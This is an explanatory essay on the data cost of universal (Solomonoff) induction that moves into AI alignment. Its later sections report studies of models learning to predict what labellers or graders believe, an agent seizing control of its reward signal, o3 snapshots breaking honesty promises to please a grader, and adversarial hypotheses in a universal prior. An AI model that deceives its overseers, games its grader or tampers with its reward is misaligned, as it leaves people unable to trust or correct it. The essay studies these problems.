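| 100 | 3,470 | 660 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 34,700 | 6,600 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 34.7 million | 6.6 million | 1 million |

In ordinary text, 100 bits is about 12 characters, 1,000 bits is a fairly long sentence, and a million bits is about 20,000 words. For forecasts off by more than 0.01, the limits for an arbitrary source are a hundred times higher. In the mushroom teacher's case, the prior must predict only the labels for $K(m)$ to be the complexity of the labelling rule alone.

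### Why the real number may be lower

These figures are upper limits, and they can be very loose when a simple hypothesis predicts nearly as well as the true one. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is a decimal with 300 patternless digits. The true hypothesis then has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the table allows 34,700 bad forecasts. But Laplace's rule of succession, which doesn't use those digits, loses only about ten bits more than the true hypothesis over a million flips. If the program for Laplace's rule takes 50 bits, the universal learner loses at most about 60 bits more than the true hypothesis, so the limit for those million flips falls to about 2,100 bad forecasts.

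A rich observation can also reveal a complex hypothesis all at once, as the repeating million-bit image does the first time it appears.

Nine hundred yes-or-no labels can form only $2^{900}$ different patterns, so they can't single out one concept among $2^{1000}$. *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable* (Balduzzi, 2014) states that the expected information gain from an observation equals the mutual information between the observation and the unknown hypothesis. For a yes-or-no label, this is at most one bit and usually less. For example, a learner that is already 99 per cent sure of a label expects to gain at most 0.08 bits from seeing it. If the learner starts with equal weights on $2^{1000}$ concepts, and the photographs reveal nothing about which one is intended, the teacher needs at least 1,000 labels to identify it. The learner may label most mushrooms correctly well before then.

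### A list written by hand

A smaller class needs fewer examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. All arithmetic is modulo 19, so only the remainder after division by 19 is kept. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes.

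If the class contains only the straight lines $ax+b$, it has $19^2 = 361$ members. Two examples determine the line, the third confirms it, and the prediction for 0 is 0. If the class contains all polynomials up to cubics, it has $19^4 = 130{,}321$ members, and identifying one takes four examples. After three examples, 19 of these polynomials still fit, and each sends 0 to a different number, so a learner that weights them equally has learned nothing about the value at 0. With all $19^{19}$ functions in the class, the same learner would know nothing about the value at the remaining input even after 18 examples.

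The functions $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$ form a class of 361, the same size as the class of straight lines, and one of them fits the three examples perfectly but sends 0 to 9. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that learning theory supports using a small class but doesn't specify which one. A small class protects against overfitting, where a rule fits the examples but fails on new cases. But if the class contains no good approximation to the truth, it will underfit, meaning that it can't fit even the examples well.

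For a class of $N$ hypotheses with equal weights, $\log_2 N$ replaces $K(m)$ in the bounds. Suppose a botanist writes down 1,024 plausible rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms. If the true rule is on the list, a learner using this list makes at most about 347 forecasts that are off by more than 0.1. If the same rule has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound for the universal learner is about 34,700.

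This comparison leaves out the work that went into the list. An inequality in Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* shows that, for any computable prior $w$ and up to a constant,

$$K(m)\le \log_2\frac{1}{w(m)}+K(w)$$

Here $K(w)$ is the complexity of the prior, which for the botanist is the complexity of the list. If a 990-bit program can generate the list, any rule on it has a complexity of at most about 1,000 bits, because 990 bits specify the list and 10 more pick out the rule. The botanist's learner starts with those 990 bits because the botanist already knew something about mushrooms.

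If the true rule is missing from the botanist's list, the universal learner eventually has the lower total loss. Suppose the best rule on the list loses 0.05 bits more per label than the true one. A weighted average of rules never has a lower total loss than the best of them, so after $n$ labels the botanist's learner has lost at least $0.05n$ bits more than the true rule. The universal learner loses at most 1,000 bits more than the true rule, so its total loss is sure to be lower than the botanist's after 20,000 labels. With only 2,000 labels, the botanist's list could easily be the better choice.

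### No sample size fits the whole class

It would be convenient to know in advance how many examples are enough. For a finite class this is possible if the examples are independent draws from one source and some rule in the class labels them all correctly. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases gets $n$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is below $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With $N$ rules, the chance that any such bad rule survives is at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

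$$n \ge \frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For the botanist's 1,024 rules, 116 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that every surviving rule is wrong on at most a tenth of mushrooms, whichever rule is true.

For infinite classes, learning theorists use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Shattering $k$ inputs takes at least $2^k$ rules, so the VC dimension of a finite class is at most $\log_2 N$. An infinite class can have a finite VC dimension too, in which case a single sample size works for the whole class.

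The class of all computable rules has an infinite VC dimension, because a program can contain a table with any labels for any finite set of inputs. Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that if the VC dimension is infinite, one can construct an input distribution for which no finite sample size is enough for the whole class. The number of examples needed therefore has to depend on the true rule, which the learner doesn't know. Even if the learner knew the rule, it couldn't in general compute the rule's complexity.

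If the source can change over time, the learner can never tell that it has seen enough, because a change may still be coming. Independent examples make the problem easier. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, gives a computable method that decides for itself when to stop. It lists all programs and requires program number $i$ to label correctly

$$n(i)=\frac{2\ln i+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(\pi^2/6)}{\varepsilon}$$

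examples, rounded up. Programs further down the list face longer tests, so the chance that any bad program ever passes stays below $\delta$. The method runs all the tests in parallel and returns the first program that passes. With the same tolerances as before, a program near position $2^{100}$ needs about 1,440 examples, and one near position $2^{1000}$ needs about 13,900.

The method always stops, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will use. The correct program may come early in the list but run very slowly. The method can't distinguish a slow program from one that never produces an answer, so it moves on to later programs with longer tests. A learner that could tell which programs stop could go through the list in order and would never need more examples than the test for the correct program requires.

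Soloveichik proves that for every computable learner for this class, there is a concept on which the number of examples the learner draws has no upper bound. The proof uses large blocks of inputs with arbitrary labels. A learner that has seen only a small part of a block can only guess the other labels, so it needs more examples to be accurate. For any given learner, one program can simulate the learner and choose labels on infinitely many blocks, so that each block forces the learner to draw more than a certain number of examples. The program computes a single fixed concept, and changing only which block the inputs come from can make the learner draw more than a million examples, or any other number. If the learner must have an error rate of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent probability, this happens with a probability of about 96 per cent.

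Ryabko's *On computability of pattern recognition problems* considers rules that apply only to inputs of one fixed length. An ideal learner that always picks the shortest program consistent with the examples needs a number of examples proportional to the true program's length. For any computable learner, the number needed in the worst case grows faster than every computable function of that length, including $2^k$ and $2^{2^k}$ for programs of length $k$. This is true even if an algorithm picks the examples.

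These results are about worst cases built to defeat a particular learner, and they don't imply that ordinary concepts are this hard to learn. Limiting the length and running time of programs removes the problem. A class of time-limited programs of up to 1,000 bits has fewer than $2^{1001}$ members. By the formula for finite classes, about 7,000 examples are enough to learn the true rule if it is in the class, but it may be too slow to be included.

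### The choice of machine costs data too

All these figures depend on the universal machine, since it determines which programs are short. If one machine needs a 10,000-bit interpreter to run another's programs, a rule that takes 1,000 bits on the second machine may take 11,000 on the first. For a deterministic source, the limit on wrong predictions would then rise from 1,000 to 11,000.

A universal prior can require as much extra data as we like. Suppose we give Solomonoff's prior a weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ and put the rest of the weight on a fair coin. The mixture is still a universal prior, and some universal machine generates it. If every bit is zero, this learner gives the next zero a probability of about one half for roughly the first million bits. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result of Leike and Hutter that universal priors can be distributed arbitrarily over strings of any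 length fixed in advance. So for a data set of known size, universality alone guarantees nothing about how well the learner will do.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory usually handle the choice of universal machine by proving only theorems that hold for every such machine. The mathematics is sound, but the theory then gives no definite forecast from ten observations, or even ten million. In *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter says that the constants are of reasonable size for reasonable machines, but we still need to know which machines are reasonable.

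Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to answer this without appealing to taste, reasoning that an unnatural computer should be hard for other computers to emulate. In the process he considered, a universal machine receives random bits until they happen to make it emulate another machine, which then receives random bits in turn, and so on. If this process had a stable distribution, the share of time it spent on each machine would measure how natural that machine was. Müller proved that no such distribution exists over the set of all computers, and argued that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too. Some smaller families of computers have a stable distribution, but then one has to choose the family.

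Averaging over all universal machines doesn't help either. Young proves that any such average is a Solomonoff prior, and that every Solomonoff prior can be written as such an average. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing a machine.

Other researchers have looked for a very simple language. *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* discusses binary lambda calculus, which John Tromp designed to work with actual program lengths instead of unknown constants. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) estimates the complexity of short strings from how often small Turing machines produce them. Both approaches give concrete numbers, but there are several simple languages and several ways to define a small machine. Calling one of them the simplest requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on any of them.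 In 2016, Leike still described the choice of machine as a big open question.

Ebtekar and colleagues start from what they call an information vantage point, meaning everything the learner can already look up, instead of trying to find a language that is simple in an absolute sense. The universal machine can read a second input $q$, which might hold a snapshot of the web. A program can then refer to anything in $q$ by its address. For example, it can include a short command to download *Hamlet* instead of the full text. If $q$ contained a copy of the 10,000-bit interpreter, a program could include just its address.

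They prove that, for any data, this learner's total log loss exceeds a rival's by at most a constant plus the number of bits the learner would have saved with access to the rival's code. That number can be far smaller than the length of the code. For example, ten million random bits in the code that are unrelated to the data would add almost nothing to the bound. A rival can achieve a much lower loss than the learner only if its code contains information about the data that $q$ lacks.

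This is the most useful of the proposals, because it explains why a specialist's program can beat the universal learner and what would close the gap. Giving the learner the botanist's books would save much of the 990 bits. But the proposal doesn't produce one natural machine, since people with different information get different priors. It also compares the learner only with its rivals. If nothing in $q$ bears on the true rule, the theorem allows the learner and all its accessible rivals to learn slowly. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a preferred machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias, the kind of assumption a universal prior was supposed to avoid. An information vantage point is such a bias, though one can examine and improve it.

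### Why the cost may be affordable

The best defence of a very large class is that the extra prediction loss from not knowing the true rule grows only with the logarithm of that rule's inverse prior weight. If the true rule starts with one millionth of the weight, the total extra loss is at most about 20 bits, and if it starts with a millionth of a millionth, at most about 40. Adding a vast number of long programs to the class takes almost no weight from the short ones, so the extra loss stays small if the true rule has a short description.

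No-free-lunch theorems show that no method beats chance when we average over all possible labellings, but almost all of these labellings are patternless. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that a preference for low complexity is enough for learning when the labels have low complexity.

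The success of data compression supports the claim about structure. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, so if real files were typical strings, compressing them would hardly ever work. Rathmanner and Hutter cite fractal compressors, which look for simple repeating regularities and do particularly well on images of natural scenery. Every successful compression also puts an upper limit on the data's Kolmogorov complexity, because the decompressor and the compressed file together make a program that prints the data. But this is evidence of structure in the photographs, while the mushroom teacher needs the labelling rule to be short.

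There is more direct evidence from machine learning. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson argues that a learner doesn't need a small class. It can keep a very flexible one and have a "soft" bias, which prefers some solutions without ruling out the others. A standard bound shows how this can work. If a hypothesis has prior weight $2^{-K}$ and we test it on $n$ independent examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the examples by at most

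$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound holds for all hypotheses at once, so it applies even if the learner chose the hypothesis after seeing the examples. Take a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, trained on a million examples. If we count every bit of the parameters, the bound is about 74, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the trained network can be compressed to 100,000 bits in a code fixed beforehand, the bound is about 0.19. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds of this general kind for models with billions of parameters.

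Such bounds are good evidence that a huge class need not require a huge number of examples. They don't show that the constants for some universal machine are small, because researchers use their experience of what works to choose the codes and the networks. A bound's usefulness also depends on how well the prior fits the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a soft preference over a universal class avoids underfitting but prevents overfitting only if the preference suits the task. If a mushroom is poisonous because of a few chemical reactions, the rule may be short for a learner that can look up some chemistry. But if a committee decided which species count as "edible" one by one, for no consistent reason, the shortest rule is barely shorter than the committee's list, and knowing the label for one species is almost no help in predicting the next.

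## Is the simplest hypothesis that fits the one we meant?

The mushroom teacher wants to know which mushrooms are poisonous, but Solomonoff's guarantees are about predicting the next label. In the theorems, the true hypothesis is the process that produces the data, which here is a person labelling photographs. A learner that correctly predicts the labellers' labels, including their mistakes, fully satisfies the guarantees.

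The learner may not select the intended concept even if its hypothesis class contains that concept. The class also contains the rule "whatever the labellers would say", and the learner compares the two by program length and fit to the data.

### The cost of labelling errors

Suppose the teacher collects 100,000 labels and 1 per cent of them are wrong. One hypothesis is the intended concept plus a 1 per cent chance of error. It gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 and each wrong one a probability of 0.01, so its total log loss in bits is

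$$99{,}000\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}+1{,}000\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}\approx 1{,}435+6{,}644\approx 8{,}080$$

A model of the labellers that predicts every label, including the wrong ones, has no loss. It therefore ends up with more weight than the intended concept if its program is longer by less than 8,080 bits, about a thousand characters of ordinary text. If its program is 7,000 bits longer, the final odds in its favour are $2^{1{,}080}$ to 1.

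Random errors are fairly harmless. If the 1,000 wrong labels are scattered at random, specifying where they are takes about 8,080 bits, so a program gains nothing by listing them. The learner then favours the intended concept plus noise, and in effect corrects the labellers.

Systematic errors are much worse. Suppose 600 of the wrong labels belong to one poisonous species that looks like an edible one, and the labellers always call it edible. A hypothesis that makes an exception for this species and treats the other 400 errors as noise loses about 3,760 bits. It beats the hypothesis we meant if the exception takes less than 4,320 bits to describe, and a description of one species easily fits within that. The learner will then be very confident that the species is edible.

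More labels of the same kind make this worse, because the number of bits needed to encode errors as noise grows with the number of labels, while the labeller model stays the same length. A labeller model that is 10,000 bits longer is 1,920 bits behind after 100,000 labels and 6,160 bits ahead after 200,000.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about systems trained to answer questions. In the paper, an evaluation simulator is a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that remains optimal under the training objective however circumstances shift is an evaluation simulator. The calculation in bits shows how soon a learner with a simplicity prior becomes one.

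### When every label is correct

Suppose instead that the labellers make no mistakes on these photographs. The intended concept and the labeller model then give the data the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. If the labeller model is 20 bits shorter, the prior odds are about a million to one in its favour, and they are the same after a billion labels.

The two hypotheses disagree about other mushrooms, such as one whose poison leaves no visible trace. A correct label for that mushroom would be strong evidence against the labeller model. But the labellers see only the photograph, so they will call the mushroom edible, as the labeller model predicts. If the model of the labellers is perfect, none of their labels can be evidence against it.

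Friedl and colleagues have a second theorem for this case. Their example is a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from an engineer who is always right about the training examples but would miss subtler bugs. If the training method treats all systems that do perfectly in training equally, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's opinion. But a simplicity prior favours the shorter program, so the theorem leaves open the possibility that such a prior would pick the intended concept.

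### Is the truth shorter than what people believe?

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this question with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

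Two reporters do equally well in training. The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's internal state and turns it into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. They give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the diamond's owner most needs the truth.

There is a decent argument that the translator is shorter than the simulator. The simulator has to model how people interpret what they see, while the translator only has to specify where a few concepts are in the predictor. One could train a separate reporter for a single question, so that the translator has to locate only one concept.

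However, the simulator's length depends only on people, while the translator's length depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, a definition of "diamond" in its terms could be very long. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit. The simulator may also be much shorter than it looks. People appear in the data, so a good predictor already has a model of them, which the reporter could use instead of containing its own. A simulator that takes a million bits to write from scratch might take only a few hundred if it can use the predictor.

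Penalising computing time might favour the translator, because it can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason from the video. But this works only if the training questions are hard enough that the simulator's reasoning takes a lot of computation. Training could also penalise reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's computation, since the translator can stop once the theft has happened, while the simulator needs the video. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber disables the camera first and steals the diamond later. What people will believe is then settled before the theft, so the earliest available answer can be false.

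The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can also earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that simplicity might favour the simulator, but not that it usually does. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some method works in every case at perhaps 50 per cent.

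### The reward and what it stands for

The same ambiguity arises when the teacher sends rewards instead of labels. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), an idealised agent has to learn its goal from what it observes. People send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that what satisfied them was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

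Suppose a robot gathers mushrooms, and the teacher enters a 1 on a keypad for every basket without poisonous mushrooms. The record fits both the goal of gathering poison-free baskets and the goal of receiving a 1. If the robot seized the keypad and entered a 1 for a poisonous basket, it would achieve the second goal, but the 1 would be a false message under the first. The robot receives no information that would let it determine which goal is right.

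The ambiguity itself is hard to deny. Whether the agent acts on it depends on how much weight each reading has and what the agent would risk by intervening, and Cohen and colleagues state their conclusion subject to a few assumptions. A simplicity prior probably makes things worse. The reading about the signal only has to refer to a number the agent already receives, while the other reading has to define poison. (AIXI avoids the ambiguity only because its formula adds up the numbers that arrive, whatever they were meant to indicate.)

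### Values and mistakes

Cohen and colleagues discuss, with reservations, one remedy called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers people's goals from their behaviour. But people make mistakes, so the learner has to work out which parts of what they do reflect their goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve this problem.

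They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and blunders. The learner knows the behaviour $\pi$ perfectly, in every situation, and looks for a pair with $p(R)=\pi$. Many pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
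|---|---|
| Pursues the reward with ordinary human mistakes | The person's actual values |
| Does what the first planner would do with the opposite reward | The opposite of the person's values |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
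| Ignores the reward and produces the person's behaviour | 0 for everything |

If someone eats a poisonous mushroom, that is a mistake under the first pair. Under the second, the person wanted to be poisoned, and their many healthy meals were the mistakes. Under the third, they wanted to do exactly what they did.

The last three pairs are close to the shortest possible. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a few instructions, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each of the last three consists of that program and a few more instructions. The second pair differs from the first by two minus signs, so it has about the same length. This assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these operations briefly.

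Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the first pair is considerably longer than the shortest ones. A correct account of someone's mistakes must include a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes.

The main problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. A learner can't rely on simplicity to choose between someone's values and their opposite if the two descriptions have nearly the same length. A difference of just 50 bits would favour the shorter description by about $10^{15}$ to 1, but we would have no reason to expect the right pair to be the shorter one, since a program that looks for the lowest value is no longer than one that looks for the highest. More observations of behaviour can't help, because every pair in the table predicts the same behaviour.

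A learner therefore needs assumptions about values or rationality that observation alone can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For example, we usually assume that people who say they regret a meal made a mistake. People often agree on such judgments, so they must share some of these assumptions, and a learner might be able to use them too.

### Finding the concept inside the program

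A learner might predict so well that its best program must represent poison somewhere, even if the labels it outputs are only the labellers' opinions. The teacher would then have to find that representation in a program nobody can read. Christiano and colleagues call a central case of this problem ontology identification.

They illustrate it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three short rules. The people in their example can see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. These people have concepts for the objects they notice, such as one that has five live cells and moves diagonally. The best predictor tracks every cell, and its rules don't mention objects. To answer a question about the five-cell object, a translator has to specify which patterns of cells count as that object. The rules are so short that the definitions of all the familiar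 objects may well be longer than the predictor.

One could search for a decoder, a program that reads the predictor's state and outputs the labels. There are fewer than $2^{501}$ decoders of up to 500 bits and $2^{100{,}000}$ possible patterns of 100,000 labels, so if a decoder that short reproduces all the labels, the match is almost certainly not a coincidence. But the decoder may be reading the predictor's representation of what the labellers believe. A decoder of 200,000 bits would be even less informative, because it could contain the labels themselves.

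Interpretability researchers try to read such representations directly. If a single unit of a neural network tracks whether the diamond is present, they can look for that unit and check how it relates to others. In the hard cases, according to Christiano and colleagues, the concept is a complicated function of the whole state. Researchers then have to choose among many possible interpretations by some standard other than agreement with human answers.

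The best program may define its own standard of simplicity. Suppose the rule for poison takes 5,000 bits in the universal machine's language. Another program might use 2,000 bits to set up a language suited to chemistry and then encode the rule in 1,000. It is 2,000 bits shorter in total, so it gets far more weight. How the learner extends the rule to new mushrooms may then depend on what is simple in the inner language, which the teacher did not choose. If an agent inside the program chooses that language, the program may be an adversarial hypothesis.

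### Choosing better examples

The teacher can look for examples on which the intended concept and the labeller model disagree. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 mushrooms that people misjudge by eye, and the labeller model gives each laboratory result a probability of 0.01. Together, those results lower the model's log-probability by about 664 bits, which easily outweighs a 20-bit advantage from the prior.

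But a new rival, "whatever the source of the label would report", now predicts the labellers' answers on their photographs and the laboratory's on the rest. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar sequence for the diamond. A person who secretly arranges the tampering can label cases that would fool an observer, and people with AI assistants can label harder cases still. In each case a reporter can simulate the better-informed human instead. The reporter's answers are then wrong only when the predictor has information that even this human lacks.

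For mushrooms, predicting the laboratory's reports may be good enough. If the laboratory detects every poison that matters, a learner that predicts its reports is as useful as one that has the intended concept. This argument is weaker when nobody has a reliable test for the hardest cases.

The teacher also has to keep systematic errors very rare. Suppose the prior favours the intended concept by 20 bits over a model of the labeller that predicts every error. If the assumed noise rate matches the actual error rate, one error in 100,000 labels lowers the intended concept's score by about 18 bits and two lower it by about 34, so it stays ahead after one error but not after two. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that people confidently judge worse than an alternative, and rechecking the few examples that most influence which reporter is selected. They are fairly optimistic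 about dealing with errors in the data, and think that a prior favouring the wrong reporter is the more fundamental obstacle.

### Would human concepts be short?

A more suitable prior could shorten the description of the intended concept. A learner that can look things up in human writing may need little more than a pointer to specify "poisonous". A neural network already trained on large amounts of text might have a similar advantage. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe the hope that such a network will find the intended behaviour simpler than the evaluators' misjudgments, and so correct them. They expect this to fail when the misjudgments follow a simple pattern, such as a tendency to reward agreement.

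Human writing also contains a lot about what people believe and which mistakes they make, so it shortens the description of the labellers too. It isn't obvious which of the two descriptions it shortens more.

Another reply is that useful concepts have short descriptions in any sensible language. Knowing whether a mushroom is poisonous helps to predict who falls ill, which animals avoid it and what a chemical test will show. A program that predicts all of these probably needs the concept, so using it for the labels too adds little to the program's length. Christiano and colleagues suggest a related way to pick out a concept from a few known facts. A diamond is hard, sparkly and found deep in the earth, so one could search the predictor for something that fits this description and then check it against everything else people know about diamonds.

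This is a good reason to think that many intended concepts are simple. But people's beliefs also help predict many things, including what they say, buy and eat. The argument works only if the intended concept is simpler than the belief, and usefulness alone doesn't establish that.

### Tests on trained models

Neural networks are not Solomonoff learners, but they too can learn either the intended rule or the labeller's. In some experiments, researchers train a strong student model on labels from a weaker teacher. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that, in results so far, students can outperform their teachers but still do worse than models trained on correct labels. It cites theoretical work that attributes this shortfall partly to students inheriting their teachers' systematic mistakes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework,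 training on the weak labels gives an inconsistent estimate, meaning one that does not converge to the target as the data grow.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow their developers' wishes or the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training. Because the two usually agree, the researchers made them conflict by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

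The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference rose from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later snapshot was much more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. The difference also tended to rise on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied. Højmark and colleagues also tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, which shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points when unmodified and 86 points in versions that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward.

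This is strong evidence that trained models can learn to follow the grader, because the design changes only what the model believes about the two preferences. It is weaker evidence about simplicity, because the grader may have rewarded some unintended behaviour during training. A model could then have learned to follow the grader from the data, as in the calculation with labelling errors. The experiment can't distinguish this from a prior preference for following the grader.

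Harris and colleagues tried to use the learner's ability to model evaluators to the teacher's advantage. During training, they told a model how reliable each evaluator was, and then asked it to act as if a better evaluator were judging it. In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied between 0.5 and 1.5, while the reward for correctly rejecting it was 1. If the rewards for agreeing were spread evenly over that range, a model that knew nothing about the evaluator would earn as much on average by agreeing with wrong answers as by rejecting them.

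Without a description of the evaluator, the trained model agreed with wrong answers 47.9 per cent of the time, about as often as before training. When training included accurate descriptions and the test described a completely unsuggestible evaluator, the rate fell to 21.6 per cent. Mismatched descriptions gave no improvement. Results varied a lot between runs, and the model learned to use the description in six of the nine.

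In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles. Describing the slant during training and asking for an unbiased article in the test raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent. The model scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the descriptions removed only part of the slant's effect. Both experiments were small and used tasks where the model probably already had the relevant concepts. Still, the results suggest that a learner can sometimes extrapolate from flawed evaluators to a better one it has never encountered. For the mushroom teacher, this would mean describing how careful each labeller was and then asking for the label a perfect expert would give.

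## Why might adversarial hypotheses dominate a universal prior?

A short program can simulate a universe, and some simulated universes may contain intelligent agents. If those agents control what the program prints, the program is an adversarial hypothesis, because its predictions depend on what they want. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that if people use a universal prior for an important decision, such programs probably make up the largest part of the prior, perhaps by far.

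### How agents could influence a forecast

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of an important forecast. People give a learner the bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which will come from someone about to spend a year thinking in a sealed room. They want to read this person's conclusions a year early and act on them, so anyone who controlled the forecast could influence what those people do.

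Christiano's argument that someone might control it has five steps:

1. The rules of a universe can be very short, as in the Game of Life.
2. In a universe that is large and lasts long enough, something like evolution may produce intelligent agents, who may spread until they control much of it.
3. Some of these agents discover that their physics is simple. They conclude that a short program simulates their universe, and that their actions affect what such a program prints.
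4. Some of them want to influence other universes. They look for worlds where someone uses a universal prior for an important decision, and work out what data that person's sensor produces.
5. They reproduce those data in their own universe, so a program that simulates them predicts the sensor correctly and keeps its weight. When the important decision comes, they switch to whatever bits will lead to the outcome they want.

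Nothing has to travel between universes. The agents' actions determine what some of the programs in the learner's prior print.

A program also needs a rule for reading bits out of the universe it simulates. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a program that simulates our universe and prints one bit every hour from 2100 onward. The bit is 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't, so people could control the output by moving iron. This program is long, so it has little weight in the prior. Agents who wanted influence would look for simpler readouts, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals.

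### When the roundabout program is shorter

The argument depends on a premise that Vlad Mikulik stated in 2018. For some strings, it takes fewer bits to specify a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string than to specify the string's intended source. The intended source is the process we would naturally have in mind, such as the physical world together with a rule for reading one camera. If the program with the reasoner is shorter by more than a few bits, it has most of the weight, and the reasoner can choose how the string continues.

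Mikulik's premise is only about some strings. Christiano makes the stronger claim that it holds for the data people would have when making an important decision.

Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to show how a roundabout program can be the shortest. It is Python, except that every letter or digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, 50 of them for "print". But Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. Writing "exec" with each letter repeated ten times and putting ordinary Python in quotation marks takes 66 characters. The saving grows quickly with length, and a program with 1,000 letters would take 10,000 characters directly but about 1,050 through "exec".

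Nearly all the shortest programs in python^10 therefore use "exec" to run ordinary Python code. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacked, these programs would bypass it. Xu worries that a simulated universe could play the same role in a universal prior that "exec" plays in python^10.

Suppose the learner has to predict what a person will type next. Xu lists four programs that could do it:

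1. Simulate the person and their immediate surroundings.
2. Simulate the whole Earth, and read off what the person types.
3. Simulate the universe from its beginning, and read off what the person types.
4. Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and read off what the person types in their simulation.

The first program has to describe the person's brain and the room in detail. The third may be much shorter, because the universe may have begun in a simple state and Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalise the vast amount of computation the program needs. But the program also has to locate one keyboard in all of space and time. The fourth would be shorter still if the other universe were simpler than ours and its inhabitants made the keyboard easy to find.

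### Counting the bits

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, compares the hypotheses with a calculation by the researcher Wei Dai. Each program has to specify laws of physics, starting conditions and a pointer to the data, so its length is roughly

$$K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{start}\mid\text{laws}) + K(\text{pointer}\mid\text{laws, start})$$

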